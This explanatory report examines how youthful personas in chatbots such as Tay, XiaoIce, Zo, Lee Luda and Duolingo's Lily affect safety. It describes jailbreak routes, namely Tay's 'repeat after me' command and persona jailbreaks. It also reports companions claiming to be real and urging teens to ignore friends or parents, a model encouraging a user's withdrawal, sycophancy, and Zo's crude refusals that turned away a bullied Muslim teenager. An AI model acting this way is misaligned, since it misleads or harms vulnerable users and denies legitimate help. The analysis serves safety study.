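# Youthful and demographic personas in consumer chatbots: effects on safety

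## What makes a chatbot sound young, and why do companies do it?

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a system that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Such a model can write like a solicitor or a bored sixteen-year-old, and companies use that range to give their products characters, some of them young. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the personality of a 19-year-old. The language-learning company Duolingo sells video calls with Lily, a sulky teenage girl. On Character.AI, users have built millions of characters themselves.

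These products raise two safety questions. The first is whether slang, casualness and eagerness to please make it easier for users to push a chatbot into saying things it should refuse to say. The second is how a young character affects the safety of minors who talk to it. Treating "sounding young" as a single trait makes both questions hard to answer, because a company decides separately what age a character claims, how it talks, whether it calls the user a friend and how readily it agrees, and each decision may carry its own risk.

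### Personas, voices and companions

A demographic persona is a character that claims or implies an age, sex, ethnicity or similar group membership. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Persona to Personalization*, a survey of role-playing systems, use the term more loosely to include occupations and personality types. They distinguish it from the character persona, which copies a known figure, and the individualized persona, which is built from one person's data. A single product can combine all three. A Socrates chatbot that tutors one pupil has a demographic persona as an ancient Greek philosopher, a character persona as Socrates, and an individualized persona as it adapts to that pupil. Demographic personas are the easiest to make. A sentence such as "You are a mathematician" is enough, because the model has already learned statistical stereotypes of the group from its training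 text. A model that receives only the words "teenage girl" will presumably rely on the stereotypes of teenage girls in that text.

A youthful voice is wording, or synthetic speech, that imitates how teenagers or young adults talk, with or without a character behind it. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT now lets you customise its personality and style* reported that OpenAI at one point added a "Gen Z" trait to ChatGPT's settings, alongside traits such as "Chatty" and "Encouraging". The trait changes the chatbot's register, or level of formality, without giving it an age. Register involves more than slang. In heise online's *Duolingo about AI video calls with Lily and more*, Zan Gilani, who leads a generative AI team at Duolingo, said that an early Korean version of the company's AI video calls went "all over the place" because Korean speakers must choose a level of formality to suit the person they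 address.

Companion chatbots can be defined by their design or by how people use them. California law defines them by what they can do. According to *Companion chatbots* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the state's definition covers AI systems that give human-like, adaptive responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations, with some exemptions. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), a study of young adolescents, also counts ChatGPT as a companion whenever a young person uses it to talk about their day or their feelings. This broad definition suits surveys of what teenagers do. For judging what companies do, it is more useful to limit the term to chatbots designed to sustain a personal or emotional relationship.

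### Three different ages

The persona age is the age the character claims, the target age is the age group the product is for, and the user age is the real age of the person typing. Tay's persona age and target age nearly matched. BuzzFeed News described the character as a 19-year-old American girl, and Microsoft's page, which Snopes (2016) quoted, listed the target audience as Americans aged 18 to 24.

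Duolingo's character Lily is a teenage girl, but the company serves "different age groups", in Gilani's words, and the learner in its own illustration of a call is studying architecture. So the person practising Spanish with her is quite often an adult.

ChatGPT for Teens is aimed at teenagers, but its persona has no age. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a product for 13- to 17-year-olds, with rules that bar romantic language and any suggestion that the program has feelings or consciousness. The personalisation options are accent colours and variations of the synthetic voice.

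A chatbot's target age can also differ from its user's age, because no company knows for certain who is typing. OpenAI moves people into the teenage version when they state an age in that range or when its software estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) said that doubtful cases would get the under-18 experience by default, with a way for adults to verify their age. Some adults will therefore get the teenage version, and teenagers whom the software takes for adults will get the adult one.

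These distinctions determine which products a rule would cover. A ban on teenage characters would apply to Lily but not to ChatGPT for Teens, while a rule for products aimed at minors would apply to ChatGPT for Teens regardless of how it sounded.

### How a persona is built

Companies usually start with the system prompt, the instructions an operator gives the model before the conversation begins. Duolingo has described the prompt for its character Lily in unusual detail. In it, Duolingo tells the model that it is a very sarcastic, introverted teenage girl. Duolingo also includes the learner's level on the CEFR, a European scale of language ability that starts at A1, as well as the exact greeting and first question to use. Duolingo found that the model's sentences were often too complex when it had to come up with that question while processing all the other instructions, so a separate request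 now generates the question while the call is still "ringing".

The software sends the model more instructions during the call. After the learner speaks, it prompts the model to check whether the learner mentioned something Lily loves (if so, "act excited"), said something inappropriate (hang up) or seems confused (rephrase). After a set number of exchanges, it instructs the model to say goodbye. Lily's enthusiasm comes from one of these instructions, so Duolingo could delete it and still keep her a sarcastic teenager.

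On apps where users build the characters, they fill in a form instead of writing a prompt. The guide to Storychat, one such app, explains that the model receives the character's description, first message, scenario and example dialogues, plus facts from a "lorebook" that the software retrieves only when a keyword comes up. The short biography on the character's public page has no effect on the model. A creator could therefore advertise a character as 17 without telling the model, or give the model that age without showing it publicly.

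Example dialogues are sample lines for the model to imitate, so a few lines of slang can make it sound young even if the word "teenager" appears nowhere in the description.

In fine-tuning, the developer trains a finished model further on selected examples, which makes a lasting change to the model itself. Chen and colleagues rate fine-tuning on role-play conversations as highly effective, but it requires prepared data and another round of training for each new persona. Prompting needs no training, though the instructions use up part of the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. Duolingo chose prompting. Gilani told heise online that the company did no fine-tuning and used OpenAI's GPT-4o directly, which means its teenage character was convincing enough to sell subscriptions without any change to the underlying model.

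Memory makes the character seem to know the user. After a call with Lily, Duolingo's software uses a model to extract important information about the learner from the transcript. It adds these facts to a list and includes the list in the next prompt, so the character can ask about the learner's two dogs, for example.

A chatbot's appearance and voice can also make it seem young. When Duolingo's character Lily stood in for the chief executive on a 2024 earnings call, Fortune (2024) described her as having purple hair over half her face, matching eyeshadow, an eye-roll and the voice of a teenager irritated at having to be there. The voice may matter more than the drawing. OpenAI warned in a report on GPT-4o, quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, that a human-like voice could worsen "increasingly miscalibrated trust", meaning trust out of proportion to the system's reliability.

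Some companies let users adjust a few of these controls. ChatGPT offers personalities such as Friendly, Efficient and Cynical, and OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes further settings for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji. OpenAI states that changing the personality does not change what ChatGPT can do or which safety rules it follows. This describes the design, and researchers have to test whether the model's capabilities and safety behaviour actually stay the same when its personality changes.

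### Why companies want a young character

Engagement is the reason companies give most openly. A Microsoft spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that the short-term aim was to make Tay "as engaging as possible". Tay's older sister product, XiaoIce, was launched by Microsoft in China in 2014 with the persona of an 18-year-old girl. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) measure its success by conversation-turns per session, the average number of turns between the chatbot and a user in one sitting. They model chatting as a series of decisions in which the software picks a skill or a reply at each turn, receives a reward based on the user's response, and moves to the next state of the conversation. The aim is to maximize the expected number of turns.

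The XiaoIce team averaged the number of turns per conversation over one to six months, because a bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can prolong a single conversation but drives people away afterwards. XiaoIce reached an average of 23 turns. None of this requires a young persona, but Microsoft wanted the persona to help with the paper's primary design goal, which was to create a companion with which users form "long-term, emotional connections".

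The choice to make XiaoIce 18 years old had another origin. Microsoft's team analysed the conversations of millions of people and labelled each person as a desirable model or not, depending on whether their messages contained swearing, bullying or inappropriate requests. Most of the desirable models were young women, so the team made XiaoIce a young woman. The youthful persona was partly an attempt to make the chatbot behave well, but the team could have copied these people's civility without copying their age.

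Evidence is mixed on whether people like friendly chatbots. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool* (2025) argues that friendliness drives both engagement and revenue. It cites OpenAI's decision in August 2025 to give ChatGPT a more muted tone, after which users complained and the company partly restored the previous model within 24 hours. In an experiment reported in *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026), by contrast, people rated simulated conversations in which the chatbot validated the user, claimed a relationship or claimed human qualities. These behaviours made the chatbot less likable and less trusted, both among 628 Americans and among 3,646 people in four countries. However, the raters were reading somebody else's conversation, and warmth may feel different to the person receiving it. The complaints to OpenAI did come from users, though probably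 the most enthusiastic ones.

Tay was "really designed to be entertainment," Kati London, the Microsoft researcher who led its development, told BuzzFeed News. Duolingo gave Fortune a related reason for Lily, saying the character's humour makes practice memorable and keeps people at it.

Duolingo chose Lily from its cast partly because learners already knew her from the app. Gilani said the team picked her because they love her sarcasm and because she is popular on social media. He also described a benefit that has little to do with youth. Most learners are too shy to try out a new language on strangers, and he hopes practicing with Lily will give them the confidence to do it.

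Making a chatbot easy to understand is a good reason to use simple language, but it is the weakest reason to give the chatbot a young character. Duolingo instructs the model in its written role-plays to use beginner's vocabulary and the simple present tense, since harder language could discourage and confuse learners. Those instructions are separate from the character's personality, so an 80-year-old character could follow them just as well. OpenAI vice president Ann O'Leary said in the Associated Press' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for teens, a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026) that the company wants answers to suit teenagers' stage of development without talking down to them. OpenAI pursues that goal without giving its product for teenagers a teenage character.

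### Two senses of manipulation

Before releasing a model, developers give it further training, called safety training, that rewards it for refusing dangerous requests and handling sensitive subjects with care. This makes bad answers less likely rather than forbidding a fixed list of sentences, so an unfamiliar wording or setting can still lead to a bad answer.

A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce something its safety training should make it refuse. Companies expect users to try this. Gilani said people are "very creative" in trying to make Duolingo's Lily say something bad, so Duolingo checks the content after every turn and ends the call if the learner's words are inappropriate.

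Sycophancy is agreement or flattery that sacrifices accuracy or the user's interests. It can appear even when no one is attacking the chatbot. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, OpenAI admitted in April 2025 that it had made ChatGPT's personality too sycophantic.

People use the word "manipulation" in two senses here. One is users steering the chatbot, which is hostile in a jailbreak but often harmless. Duolingo had to add a way for learners to steer. When a learner told its character Lily that they had finished the Spanish course, Lily used to ask about Swiss folk music, because that was the planned topic. The software now checks whether the learner wants to lead the conversation.

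In the other sense, the chatbot influences users, which it can do without intending to. *Social AI Companions*, a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families, gives examples from its tests. Companions said that they were real and that they ate and slept. When testers mentioned that friends were worried about their use, the companions discouraged them from listening. They also backed plans to drop out of school or ignore parents. These tests show that the products could respond this way, but not how often real teenagers received such replies.

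Both can happen in the same exchange. For example, a teenager might pressure a chatbot into approving a plan and then act on that approval.

### One reply, changed four times

Suppose a 15-year-old writes that they want to quit their team without telling their parents. The first row of the table is a neutral reply, and each later row keeps the earlier changes and adds one more.

| What the designer adds | The reply |
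|---|---|
| Nothing (neutral reply) | "You can leave a team if it no longer suits you. Try to work out what is bothering you first. Your parents will probably find out, so it is better that they hear it from you." |
| Slang | "ngl you can quit if it's not it anymore. figure out what's bugging you first tho. your parents are prob gonna find out so better they hear it from you" |
| A claimed age | "i'm 16 so i get it. ngl you can quit if it's not it anymore. figure out what's bugging you first tho. your parents are prob gonna find out so better they hear it from you" |
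| A claimed friendship | "i'm 16 so i get it, and you're my friend, i'm always around. ngl you can quit if it's not it anymore. figure out what's bugging you first tho. your parents are prob gonna find out so better they hear it from you" |
| Agreement | "i'm 16 so i get it, and you're my friend, i'm always around. ngl you're right, just quit. your parents don't need to know" |

Slang changes the register of the advice but not its substance. The claimed age is a falsehood, since a program has no age, and it invites more falsehoods, because a teenager may well ask which school the 16-year-old goes to. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) classes such inventions as "personal history", which includes childhood memories and life events. It has a separate category for explicit references to a friendship or romance with the user, which covers the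 claimed friendship. A chatbot can claim friendship without using slang or giving an age. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) includes the standard English sentence "I'm here to be a supportive friend" among its examples.

Only the last change affects the advice. It removes the mention of the parents and the question about what is wrong. OpenAI's principles for under-18s call for encouraging offline relationships and for extra care when a teenager asks to keep unsafe behaviour secret. Quitting a team is hardly unsafe in itself, but the secrecy matters a good deal if the reason is an injury or a bullying coach. If the chatbot agrees at once, that reason won't come out.

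A chatbot can express sympathy without agreeing with the user. Any of the first four replies could open with "That sounds exhausting" without weakening the advice. Anthis and colleagues distinguish between reflecting a person's feelings back to them and telling them that their conduct is normal or justifiable, and only the second comes close to endorsing the plan.

The changes can also come in a different order. "Your decision is sound, and there is no need to inform your parents" contains no slang, age or friendship, yet it is as bad as the reply in the last row. The slangy reply in the second row still sends the teenager to their parents. OpenAI's help pages give a real but milder example, in which someone asks whether they are overthinking an unanswered message. The Friendly personality chats about how brains fill in blanks and the Efficient one curtly says that an hour's silence is not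 unusual, but both reach the same judgement.

Experiments differ in how finely they separate these features. Kim and colleagues wrote two conversations (175 and 179 words) about a pupil whose group ignored their ideas, with similar advice in both. The warm version combines first-person feeling, validation and promises of support, so a difference in how readers respond cannot be attributed to any one of them. The pupil also says the day was "awful" in one conversation but that it "wasn't good" in the other. *CompanionSim* comes closer to the distinctions in the table because its simulator targeted one behaviour at a time. It ran 20 conversations for each combination of 16 conditions and seven kinds of use, 2,240 in all.

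A company that trains a chatbot to be friendly may unintentionally make it somewhat more likely to agree with users, because the two traits may be linked inside the model even if designers can choose them separately. The NYU Stern centre cites a July 2025 paper from the Oxford Internet Institute which found that optimising language models for warmth made them less reliable.

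## Did the young persona cause the failures of Tay and Lee Luda?

Microsoft's Tay and the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda both had the persona of a young woman, produced hateful messages soon after launch, and went offline within three weeks. Critics have blamed the personas, but they mix the claim that a young character attracts abusive users with the claim that it makes a system easier to corrupt once those users arrive. The two claims need separate evidence because a chatbot could attract heavy abuse and withstand it, or attract very little and be easily corrupted.

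### Tay's sixteen hours online

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe on 23 March 2016. It aimed the chatbot at 18- to 24-year-olds, the dominant users of mobile chat services in the United States according to Tay's official site, as quoted by Snopes. Microsoft built Tay's voice from anonymised public data and material from a staff that included improvisational comedians. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft kills 'inappropriate' AI chatbot that learned too much online*, Tay used a lot of slang and tried to answer people's messages and photos with jokes.

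The attack began the same day. The researcher Russell Thomas, writing on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), traced it to /pol/, a section of the anonymous message board 4chan whose users enjoy provoking mainstream people and institutions. A thread about Tay opened there at 11:00. For nearly six hours its users sent Tay provocations more or less at random, which amused them but did little damage. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered that Tay would obey the command "repeat after me", and five minutes later someone posted instructions on the board.

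Tay was soon praising Hitler and attacking feminists. Microsoft suspended the account after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Its last message was still in the young persona's style: "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx". On 25 March Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote that the company was "deeply sorry" for the tweets, as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). About a week after the launch, Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on while working on it, and it spammed hundreds of followers.

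### How users put words in Tay's mouth

The best-documented way to make Tay post hateful tweets was to tell it to repeat them. CNNMoney (2016) reported that Tay would tweet whatever a user told it to repeat, and that other users tricked it into agreeing with hateful statements. Microsoft admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack" but, as Thomas pointed out, did not acknowledge the repeat command as the cause.

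The command's origin can only be inferred. Thomas, who had no access to Microsoft's code and said he might be wrong, guessed that the company's developers had used the command for testing and forgotten to remove it. In *Repeat After Me*, the flyingpenguin blogger, whose complaints had prompted Thomas to investigate, blames leftover rules from ALICE, an open-source library for rule-based chatbots. If the two bloggers are right, the flaw came from generic chatbot software and would have been just as exploitable in a bank's help-desk chatbot.

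It is much less clear whether Tay also learned hateful language from its users. Microsoft had promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people, while CNNMoney described one central program that picked up new language from everyone. Many commentators concluded that abusive text had entered the shared system and reappeared in other conversations. Thomas made this claim too, then withdrew it the same day because he could find no case of Tay reusing the inserted text later.

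Some offensive replies appeared without the command. One linked the comedian Ricky Gervais to Hitler and atheism, and Thomas thought the software had clumsily assembled the sentence from a large body of text. Kris Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, told the Los Angeles Times that Tay had probably reflected things people told it, perhaps more than once, and had not "learned" racism.

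Microsoft could script safer behaviour for Tay without changing its slangy persona. Thomas found a rule to guard against trolling about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video-game world. Hammond thought Microsoft had not prepared for most sensitive words and topics. The persona may still have contributed a little to the failure, because a designer who wants playful answers will be reluctant to make a chatbot refuse provocative questions. No one outside Microsoft has been able to test this on Tay.

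### Why did XiaoIce survive, and what did Zo's caution cost?

Microsoft had reason to expect Tay to do better because its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce, which had the persona of an 18-year-old girl, was already popular. Fortune reported that XiaoIce was talking to 15 million people on the social network Weibo alone when Tay launched. According to Motherboard, XiaoIce had never faced the kind of abuse that overwhelmed Tay. The two chatbots had nearly the same persona but differed in many other ways.

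| | Tay | XiaoIce |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 19-year-old American girl | 18-year-old girl (in China) |
| Platform | Twitter, Kik and GroupMe | WeChat, QQ, Weibo and others, more than 40 by 2018 |
| Audience | Americans aged 18 to 24, though anyone on Twitter could join in | Chinese users at first, later users in five countries |
| Learning from users | Promised by Microsoft, but the method is not public | Stored conversations, filtered them and reused them as replies |
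| Moderation | Scripted rules on some topics, and a command that bypassed judgement altogether | Cleaned databases and hand-written replies in place of offensive ones |

A chatbot can clearly learn from its users without failing, since XiaoIce did. By May 2018 Microsoft had collected more than 30 billion pairs of messages and replies from XiaoIce's conversations, and Zhou and colleagues report that 70% of its replies came from its own past chats. The difference is that Microsoft's software checked each pair before storing it. It removed inappropriate content and also used the young persona as a filter, keeping only replies that suited a reliable, sympathetic and affectionate girl.

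Users did insult XiaoIce. Zhou and colleagues print a long conversation in which a user calls it stupid, shameless and a liar, and the chatbot banters back. They also admit that filtering has limits, because even "Yes" can be offensive in the wrong context. The users who tricked Tay into agreeing with hateful statements may have exploited the same weakness.

The comparison with XiaoIce is imperfect. Zhou and colleagues worked for Microsoft, and they describe XiaoIce as it was in 2018, when its filters may have been better than in 2016. Twitter's openness probably made humiliating Tay more entertaining, but Weibo is a public network too. China's strict online censorship may also have protected XiaoIce from some attacks while creating other problems for it. Reuters reported in 2017 that Tencent had removed XiaoIce from the QQ messenger after users circulated its unpatriotic answers. Even so,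 XiaoIce is strong evidence that a teenage-girl persona is not enough to produce a failure like Tay's.

Microsoft tried again in English with Zo in December 2016. Zo also talked like a teenage girl, but it avoided sensitive topics far more strictly than Tay. In Quartz in 2018, the journalist Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin reported that Zo refused to discuss a subject if a message contained words connected with Islam, Judaism or the Middle East, whatever the sentence meant. Zo responded sympathetically when Stuart-Ulin wrote about being bullied, but refused to talk about religion when the message said that the bullying was for being Muslim. Such a filter makes it harder to get hate speech out of a chatbot, but it also turns away a Muslim teenager who explains why they are being bullied.

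### Lee Luda and the private messages behind the persona

The Seoul startup Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student, on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. More than 750,000 people used it within three weeks, and over 80% of them were teenagers, according to Lee's 2021 Korea Times article *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics*. Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* describes a casual style so natural that the chatbot could handle shifts in meaning between slang terms.

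The first scandal was about sexual harassment. On 30 December a post about sexualising Luda appeared on Arca.live, a forum with mostly male users, and people on such forums shared guides to getting sexual replies. Others published Luda's hateful replies about lesbians, disabled people and priority seats for pregnant women. Scatter Lab defended the chatbot on 8 January and announced its suspension three days later. The Korea Times' *AI developer to discard data used in controversial 'female' chatbot* (2021) reported that by the end of that week the company had said it would discard the database and the learning algorithms.

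Users spoke of "training" Luda, but Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, said that the system would not immediately learn from their conversations (The Korea Herald, *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time*, 2021). Oh concludes that it relied on data from before the launch, so the guides probably taught people how to steer a single conversation towards replies that Luda already had.

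Those replies came from real people. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* describes the findings of the country's privacy regulator. Scatter Lab trained the model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people. Luda answered each user by selecting a message from a database of 100 million written by women in their twenties. The messages came from the company's own apps, including Science of Love, where people submitted private chats to learn whether the other person liked them.

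Luda's persona did affect the system. Oh reports that Scatter Lab filtered out material that did not fit a female student, such as talk of military service or professional work. The remaining material drew heavily on how young women write to people they are dating. Oh suggests that this explains how Luda could respond to sexual requests at all. That is plausible, though Scatter Lab has not published the data. The source of the messages may also matter more than the age of the people who wrote them. A 50-year-old character built from flirtatious private messages might have had the same problem.

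The hateful replies are less obviously connected to youth. Many of those reported in the press were general statements of dislike, such as that "they" were creepy or disgusting. Software that answers questions by picking existing sentences could take a remark about insects and use it to answer a question about lesbians. This mechanism is a guess, but it would explain how ordinary private chats could produce so much apparent hatred.

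Scatter Lab's safeguards were weak. Kim told Chae in *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (2021) that the company had run a pilot with some 2,000 people for about six months and had banned the violent and biased keywords that came up. Around 820,000 people then talked to Luda and found many other ways to draw out discriminatory remarks. Scatter Lab and Zo both relied on word filters, which cannot distinguish a slur from a question about one, but Scatter Lab's list was too short and Zo's blocking was too crude.

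In April 2021 the regulator ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations of privacy law. It found that a clause about "New Service Development" in the apps' login terms was not explicit consent. The company had also posted 1,431 messages on the code-sharing site GitHub that revealed 22 first names and other personal details. It was also accused of collecting data from more than 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent. The penalty was for mishandling data, so it is not an official judgment of the persona.

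### What changed when Luda came back

Scatter Lab kept the female student persona when it released Luda 2.0 in October 2022. *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*, by Lee in Asia Economy, lists the changes. Luda 2.0 used a generative model to write new sentences, whereas the earlier version selected sentences that people had written. Scatter Lab also pseudonymised the personal information in its training data, moved the service to its own platform, and added a system to detect abuse and penalise users for it.

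Scatter Lab rated 99.56% of a random sample of replies as safe, against a target of 99%. People use the chatbot heavily, and at that rate someone who receives 300 replies would get one or two unsafe ones on average, although most unsafe replies probably occur in abusive conversations. The company did the rating itself. It also made all its changes at once, so the figure cannot show which measure helped, but it suggests that the company could keep the persona and still make most replies acceptable.

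### Does a young female persona attract abuse?

Lee Jae-woong, former chief executive of the car-sharing company Socar, made the best-known argument against Luda's design. He wrote that a woman of Luda's age easily becomes a target of sexual harassment in South Korean society, and that developers who had thought about this would have chosen a different age and gender. His argument is about who would use the chatbot and what they would try, and doesn't depend on any flaw in the software.

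Kim disagreed. He said he had expected the abuse after seeing how people treated chatbots in the company's earlier services, and that it made no big difference whether the character was male or female. He was defending his product, but he also had access to conversations from those services. Scatter Lab denied that it had created Luda for sexual harassment and said that women in their twenties and thirties had developed the character. The product chief, Choi Ye-ji, said in a broadcast interview that the main target audience was teenage girls and women in their twenties and thirties. None of this rebuts Lee Jae-woong's criticism, because a character can attract harassers whatever its makers intended.

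The best available counts of how users treated Luda come from screenshots of conversations posted on a fan forum. *Assessing How Users Display Self-Disclosure and Authenticity in Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022) collected 639 screenshots that users had posted in the first eight days of January 2021. In 104 of them, the user was friendly to Luda in the chat but mocking or hostile in the title of the post. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) used 609 of the same screenshots and counted 84 conversations (about 14%) involving sexual perversion or harassment and 59 involving hate speech or controversial issues. In 300 conversations, nearly half, the user was not testing the chatbot in any way.

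So harassment was common on the forum, though well short of the majority. But people chose which conversations to post, and one week of posts on a fan forum is a poor guide to how 750,000 users behaved. A larger problem is that there is no comparison. To show that the persona attracted the abuse, someone would have to release the same chatbot as an older woman or a young man and count again. Scatter Lab later added a male character, a 25-year-old art student called Kang Da-on, according to Asia Economy. Comparing abuse rates for the two characters on the same platform would be a fair test of Kim's claim, although it would reveal little about the effect of age because both characters are young.

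Tay is weaker evidence for this claim than people often assume. The thread on /pol/ was titled "Tay - New AI from Microsoft", and its users liked embarrassing the mainstream. A large company inviting all of Twitter to teach its new chatbot may have been enough to tempt them, even without the persona. The contrast between a cheerful girl and Nazi slogans surely added to the joke, but much of the abuse was racist and political, whereas Luda's first scandal was directly about its character as a young woman.

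Lee Jae-woong's argument is therefore plausible for Luda, and a company planning such a character should expect sexual harassment from the first day. Even in Luda's case, the evidence cannot separate the effect of youth from that of gender. Oh asks whether the outcome would have been different if Luda had been male, but does not answer.

### Does it make the system easier to corrupt?

Neither case gives much support to the claim that the young persona caused the failure. Tay's clearest failure was a command that made it repeat any text, and an older character with that command would have repeated the same slogans. Thomas also quotes a developer who wrote on the forum Hacker News that one vitriolic user had made their chatbot casually racist within a day or two. The developer says the program picked up words from whoever talked to it and doesn't mention a young persona. An anonymous anecdote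 is weak evidence, but it fits the other evidence that unfiltered learning is dangerous whatever the persona's age.

XiaoIce also suggests that a young persona doesn't by itself cause such failures, since it combined a teenage persona with learning from users and avoided a comparable collapse. Luda is more complicated because Scatter Lab used the persona to select which private messages went into the reply database, which may have made sexual replies easier to obtain. But the weakness was in the data that the company chose to make the character convincing, and it replaced that method without making Luda older.

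In all these systems, the designers put the persona into the data and the rules by hand. A current language model receives the persona as an instruction alongside the user's messages. That instruction could affect what the model agrees to do, and only experiments on current models can measure any such effect.

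## Do slang and a young character weaken a model's safeguards?

Giving a language model a character can make it answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The size of this effect depends mainly on the character's personality and on how the company trained the model. Studies that happen to include teenage characters have found little sign that a character's young age adds to the danger. The effect of slang is harder to judge because researchers who vary the style of language have mostly tested lists, poems and emotional tones.

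### Mapping characters inside a model

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations, which later layers use to predict the next word. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used activations to map characters in three openly available models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers chose 275 roles, including editor, ghost and teenager, and wrote five system prompts for each. The model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, such as how it viewed people who take credit for others' work, giving 1,200 answers per role. Another model picked out the answers in which the role was recognisable, and the researchers averaged the activations behind those answers to get the role's position on the map. To locate the model's default persona, they asked the same questions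 without assigning a character.

The team then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The main direction was almost the same in all three models, with consultants, reviewers and evaluators towards one end and bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures towards the other. The default persona, the helpful assistant that companies create through further training, was almost at the far end on the consultants' side.

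The Assistant Axis is a simpler way to measure the same thing. Lu and colleagues took the average activations of the default persona and subtracted the average for all the roles the model played fully. A model's position along the resulting direction shows how closely the model resembles its default persona at that moment.

The role "teenager" is not among the five roles nearest either end of the main direction in any of the three models, but it does stand out on lesser directions. In Qwen and Llama, it appears with "amateur" and "procrastinator" at the individual end of a scale that runs loosely from collective to individual. In Gemma, it appears beside "teacher", "tutor" and "assistant". Most of what makes the role distinctive in these models has little to do with distance from the assistant.

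Writers often give teenage characters attitudes that are far from a model's default persona. The team also mapped 240 personality traits, and "flippant" and "irreverent" were among the five least like the default in both Qwen and Llama. The five also included "sarcastic" for Llama and "goofy" for Qwen. Judging by this map, the sarcasm in Duolingo's prompt for Lily probably moves a model further from its default than her age does.

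### Does distance from the assistant lead to harmful answers?

Models are more likely to give harmful answers the further they move from the assistant. Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 conversation openings, and followed each opening with 440 harmful questions, one at a time. The correlation between distance from the assistant and harmful answers was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the rate of harmful answers also depended on the character. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

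A correlation like this could arise just because wicked characters are far from the assistant. To test for a causal effect, the team pushed the models along the axis by adding to their activations. They used jailbreaks that assign the model a character likely to comply. These drew harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without a character. Pushing the models towards the assistant end cut the harmful share significantly, and pushing them away raised it slightly, so the axis has some causal influence on safety. The jailbreaks' high success rates don't indicate what a teenage character would do, because the jailbreak characters were designed to misbehave.

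A model can also leave its default persona when nobody has given it a character, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their default assistant persona while helping with code and writing. They drifted furthest in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of whether AI is conscious.

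The lowest positions followed messages in which users made emotional confessions, demanded that the model describe its inner experience, or asked it to write in a particular voice. The last kind is relevant to slang because a company that tells its chatbot to talk like a teenager is also asking for a particular voice. But the requests in the study came from users who wanted creative writing, and a standing instruction from the operator may work differently.

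Drift seems to depend mostly on the user's latest message, whose content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. In one conversation, Qwen began as an information broker helping with insider trading and moved back towards the assistant persona after a run of ordinary practical questions. This is mildly reassuring for a homework helper but less so for a companion chatbot, because a user who confides in it every evening keeps sending the kind of message that causes drift. In one simulation, a distressed user gradually withdrew from other people, and Qwen promised to be with them forever and encouraged the withdrawal.

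### What activation capping does

Lu and colleagues propose a remedy, activation capping, which stops a model from moving too far from the assistant. At chosen layers, the software changes the activations as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the layer's activations, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is above τ, the term on the right is zero and nothing changes. If it is below τ, the software adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. For example, if τ is 5 and v has length one, a position of 3 becomes 5 and a position of 7 stays at 7.

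The team set the limit so that a quarter of about 912,000 recorded answers fell below it, which put it at roughly the default persona's average. They applied it to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence held steady, and a few settings improved some of them slightly.

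Qwen could still play a character when capped. In the insider-trading conversation, it accepted the role but suggested ethical alternatives or refused. A company might be able to keep a teenage character while limiting the damage, although none of the four tests measured how convincing a character remains. However, capping requires access to the model's activations, so a company that rents a model from another developer, as Duolingo does for Lily, could not apply it without the developer's help.

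None of the three models was a frontier model, and none used the step-by-step reasoning that is now common. The users in the drift conversations were simulated. The finding that a character can move a model away from its safest behaviour is well supported for these models, but the exact numbers may not apply to a current commercial chatbot.

### How safe are the characters people actually use?

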